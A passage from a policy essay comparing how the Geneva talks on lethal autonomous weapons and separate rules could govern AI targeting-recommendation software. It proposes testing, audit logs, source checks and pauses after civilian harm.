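- The recommender shows an officer one warehouse, with the images and reports behind the suggestion, and does nothing until the officer decides.
- The ranker sorts all 5,000 buildings, shows the officer the top 50 and hides the rest.
- The veto system sends an armed drone to attack a warehouse after 60 seconds unless the officer objects.

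### What the Geneva talks cover

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts from the member states, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

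The veto system fits this description even though an officer is watching. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it, so long as it can work without human input. The recommender and the ranker don't fit the description because somebody must act on their output.

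The experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that its description of autonomous weapons refers to what a system can do, not what its designers meant it for, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. On the chair's reading, it would seem to count as an autonomous weapon in both modes.

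He also distinguished between two ways of choosing targets. If planners name only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon chooses among the tanks it finds, the description covers the weapon. If planners have picked out a particular enemy formation, a weapon sent against it seems to fall outside the description. The chair did not say how carefully planners must choose the formation. Staff could approve a formation that software had nominated, with one click, and then release a weapon that chooses vehicles within it. Careless review of the software's advice would then also exempt the weapon from the rules.

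### One set of rules

Blanchard and Bruun write that decision-support software can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon if its operators passively approve whatever it recommends. Some Israeli officers described reviews that were close to this. If a reviewer almost never stops a wrong recommendation, people in a targeted building are hardly safer than they would be if the software launched the strike itself.

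A single set of rules would also make it harder for a state to avoid a ban by adding an approval button. The wording about capability already partly prevents this, since it covers any weapon that can fire without approval, even if the weapon has a button. But if a manufacturer made approval compulsory, the weapon would fall outside the description, even if its operators pressed the button every time.

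The same software can advise a user or cue a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that connect decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that it automatically cues a weapon for the user. If separate treaties covered targeting software and autonomous weapons, the same software might face different definitions and tests depending on how a unit had set it up at the time.

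Much of the 2025 draft could apply to targeting software with little change. Its proposed measures include testing systems in realistic simulations, training operators, reducing automation bias, and limiting the types of target and the number of engagements. For the ranker, the limit on engagements might become a maximum number of nominations per reviewer per shift. Other measures would not carry over. For example, the draft suggests that weapons should be able to deactivate or destroy themselves, but this would not remove a mistaken name from an approved target list.

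Rules written for autonomous weapons can be unsuitable for software that only advises. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. If states applied the same limits to targeting software, they would outlaw Lavender's reported function. They would also stop the recommender from nominating the warehouse, which is a military objective only because of what it holds, although officers could still find it by hand and lawfully bomb it. The ICRC wrote these limits for weapons that attack without anyone approving the particular target, and they are hard to justify for a recommender whose user has the evidence and time to check its recommendations.

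### Separate rules

Blanchard and Bruun's comparison gives good reasons to treat autonomous weapons and decision-support software differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, so the main safeguards are limits that people set beforehand and a way to intervene. When decision-support software makes the same mistake, someone must believe the output and act on it before anyone is hurt, so the main safeguard is the user's ability to challenge it.

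Decision-support software also has no single moment of attack for a rule to cover. One program might add a building to a database in March, another might rank it in June, and a third might propose a bomb on the morning of the strike. The most important thing the ranker does may be to leave a target out. Suppose that building 51 holds as much ammunition as building 12 but has no neighbours. Under the law, an attacker who can choose between targets of similar value should choose the one that endangers civilians least, but an officer who never sees building 51 cannot choose it, even if a human must approve every strike.

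A rule on autonomous weapons would also not cover a veto system that has no weapon attached. For example, software might add a warehouse to the approved target list because no officer objected within an hour, and a pilot might bomb it the next day. The weapon is not autonomous, because a person released the bomb, but nobody actively chose the target. Only a rule about nominations would cover this case.

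It is hard to decide what such a rule should cover. Blanchard and Bruun's definition of decision-support systems includes tools for supply and wargaming, and a rule that broad would also cover digital maps and Ukraine's artillery calculators. Limiting the rule to AI would narrow it, but would exempt the old database entry behind the Minab strike. A better definition would be based on function, covering any software that proposes a particular person or object for attack, or that determines which candidates a reviewer sees. The rule's duties would also have to extend to the records behind those proposals, or it would still miss the Minab error.

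A new negotiation would be slow. States have been discussing autonomous weapons for 13 years, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Blanchard and Bruun also warn that two processes could produce contradictory rules. They think the similarities and differences between targeting software and autonomous weapons could justify joint talks, separate talks or no special talks, and that the choice will depend on political will. They still recommend that states consider a separate process. Nadibaidze and colleagues want practical guidance and training for users, along with international norms that could be legally binding or develop from shared standards.

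### Existing law

Russia rejects the need for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its delegate said that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. His argument was about weapons, but it is stronger for decision support, where a person still has a duty to verify each target. The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike found a violation without needing a rule about software.

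Existing law deals well with the recommender. An officer who approves the warehouse without taking feasible steps to check it has already broken a rule. Responsibility is also fairly simple to assign for the veto system, because the commander who switches it on must judge whether 60 seconds is enough. The ranker is harder because the officer may have checked the 50 visible buildings properly, in which case the fault may lie with whoever set the cut-off, perhaps months earlier. That person has legal duties too, but investigators could hardly prove a breach without a record of what the software hid.

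It is also unclear whether the law requires anyone to examine the software before a war. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun find it uncertain how far this applies to decision-support software. They report that the ICRC considers a review necessary if the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. Türkiye's delegate said in September that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

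Russia is therefore largely right that the basic duties exist. But those duties are of limited use if nobody can check whether a force has met them, which is a better argument for rules on testing and records than for a ban.

### The November 2026 conference and other measures

By early September, 76 states supported negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Seventy of them were voting members of the convention, up from 66 in August (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Human Rights Watch also reported that Russia and the United States had weakened the experts' text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had forced last-minute changes, and that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing. Britain and China asked for a mandate that all members could accept.

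The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November. Members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed negotiating a binding instrument straight away. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported from Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it.

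Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua. A protocol would probably not affect Ukraine's main use of Delta, in which a commander approves the strikes. It would probably not affect most of the software that Israel and the United States use to choose targets either, so their opposition to it is weak evidence of how they would respond to rules for decision support.

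In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for informal talks in Geneva on military AI more broadly, covering its risks, its opportunities and possible rules, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Those talks could include targeting software. The United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against them. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and talks without the United States and Israel, whose targeting software has drawn the most scrutiny, would have limited effect.

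In the United States, the House committee used its version of the defence bill to demand the Minab report. The report could reveal what went wrong, but the demand sets no standard for the software. Nine days after the strike on the school, Steve Feinberg promised testing standards for Maven, but he presented them as a benefit of Maven's new budget status, not as a response to the strike.

### Duties that could apply to targeting software

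Governments could adopt the following duties in national law or policy without waiting for the talks in Geneva to produce an agreement. Rival armies are unlikely to show each other their target files, so those checking compliance would mostly be military inspectors, courts, legislators with security clearance, and allies who can make their support conditional on access.

Testing before use should cover the officers as well as the software, with the threshold and time limits they will have in war. It should include sites that nobody may attack, such as schools and hospitals. If the software nominates none of 300 such sites, its true error rate on them could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a country with 10,000 of them, that would mean up to 100 wrong nominations. For the ranker, testers would also have to examine a sample of the items it does not show.

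An inspector could keep the test cases secret so that developers cannot tune the software to pass. The inspector would also record a digital fingerprint of the approved version and compare it with that of the version in use. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Maven's developers issued a new version about every 90 days during the Army's exercises, so a test that took six months would be out of date by the time it finished. It would be more practical to run a short test after each change and a full test after a major one.

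Blanchard and Bruun list audit trails among the measures from the autonomous-weapons debate that also suit decision-support software. The log would need to record which strikes used which tool, what each program proposed, what it displayed to the reviewer and what the reviewer did, including refusals. If strikes go ahead unless an officer vetoes them, the log should distinguish deliberate approval from a failure to respond.

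Inspectors could check that the log is complete by comparing it with the records armies already keep of the bombs and missiles they use. Any munition without a log entry would reveal a gap. The force could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a court or a parliamentary committee, which would learn nothing secret from it. The fingerprint would reveal later changes to the log, but not entries that were false from the start.

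The software could refuse to forward a building unless its nomination includes a recent image, two independent sources, and any evidence against targeting it. This rule would probably have exposed the walls and gates at Minab. But staff could fill in every field without meeting the rule's purpose. For example, they could count a mistranslated call and a score based on that call as two sources.

Auditors would therefore have to take a random sample of files and trace the sources in each back to their origin. If 5 per cent of all files break the rule, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. Troops under fire would need an exemption, and auditors could use a sudden rise in exemptions to decide where to look.

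The 2025 draft requires states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law, but does not specifically require them to stop using the system during the investigation. A pause after grave civilian harm need not halt a whole campaign. After Minab, commanders could have suspended strikes on fixed sites whose records nobody had recently checked, while continuing to attack missile launchers that crews could see. That would have addressed the risk that other old records had the same defect.

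A credible report that a strike had killed, say, ten or more civilians could start a 72-hour pause, which an independent inspector could extend or end. The pause should not depend on the attacker admitting fault, because the attacker could then avoid it by delaying its inquiry. An enemy might invent deaths to obtain a pause, but keeping the initial pause short would limit what the enemy gained. Outsiders could use satellite images to see whether strikes on fixed sites had stopped, but an inspector would need the log to find out whether staff had rechecked the records before the strikes resumed.
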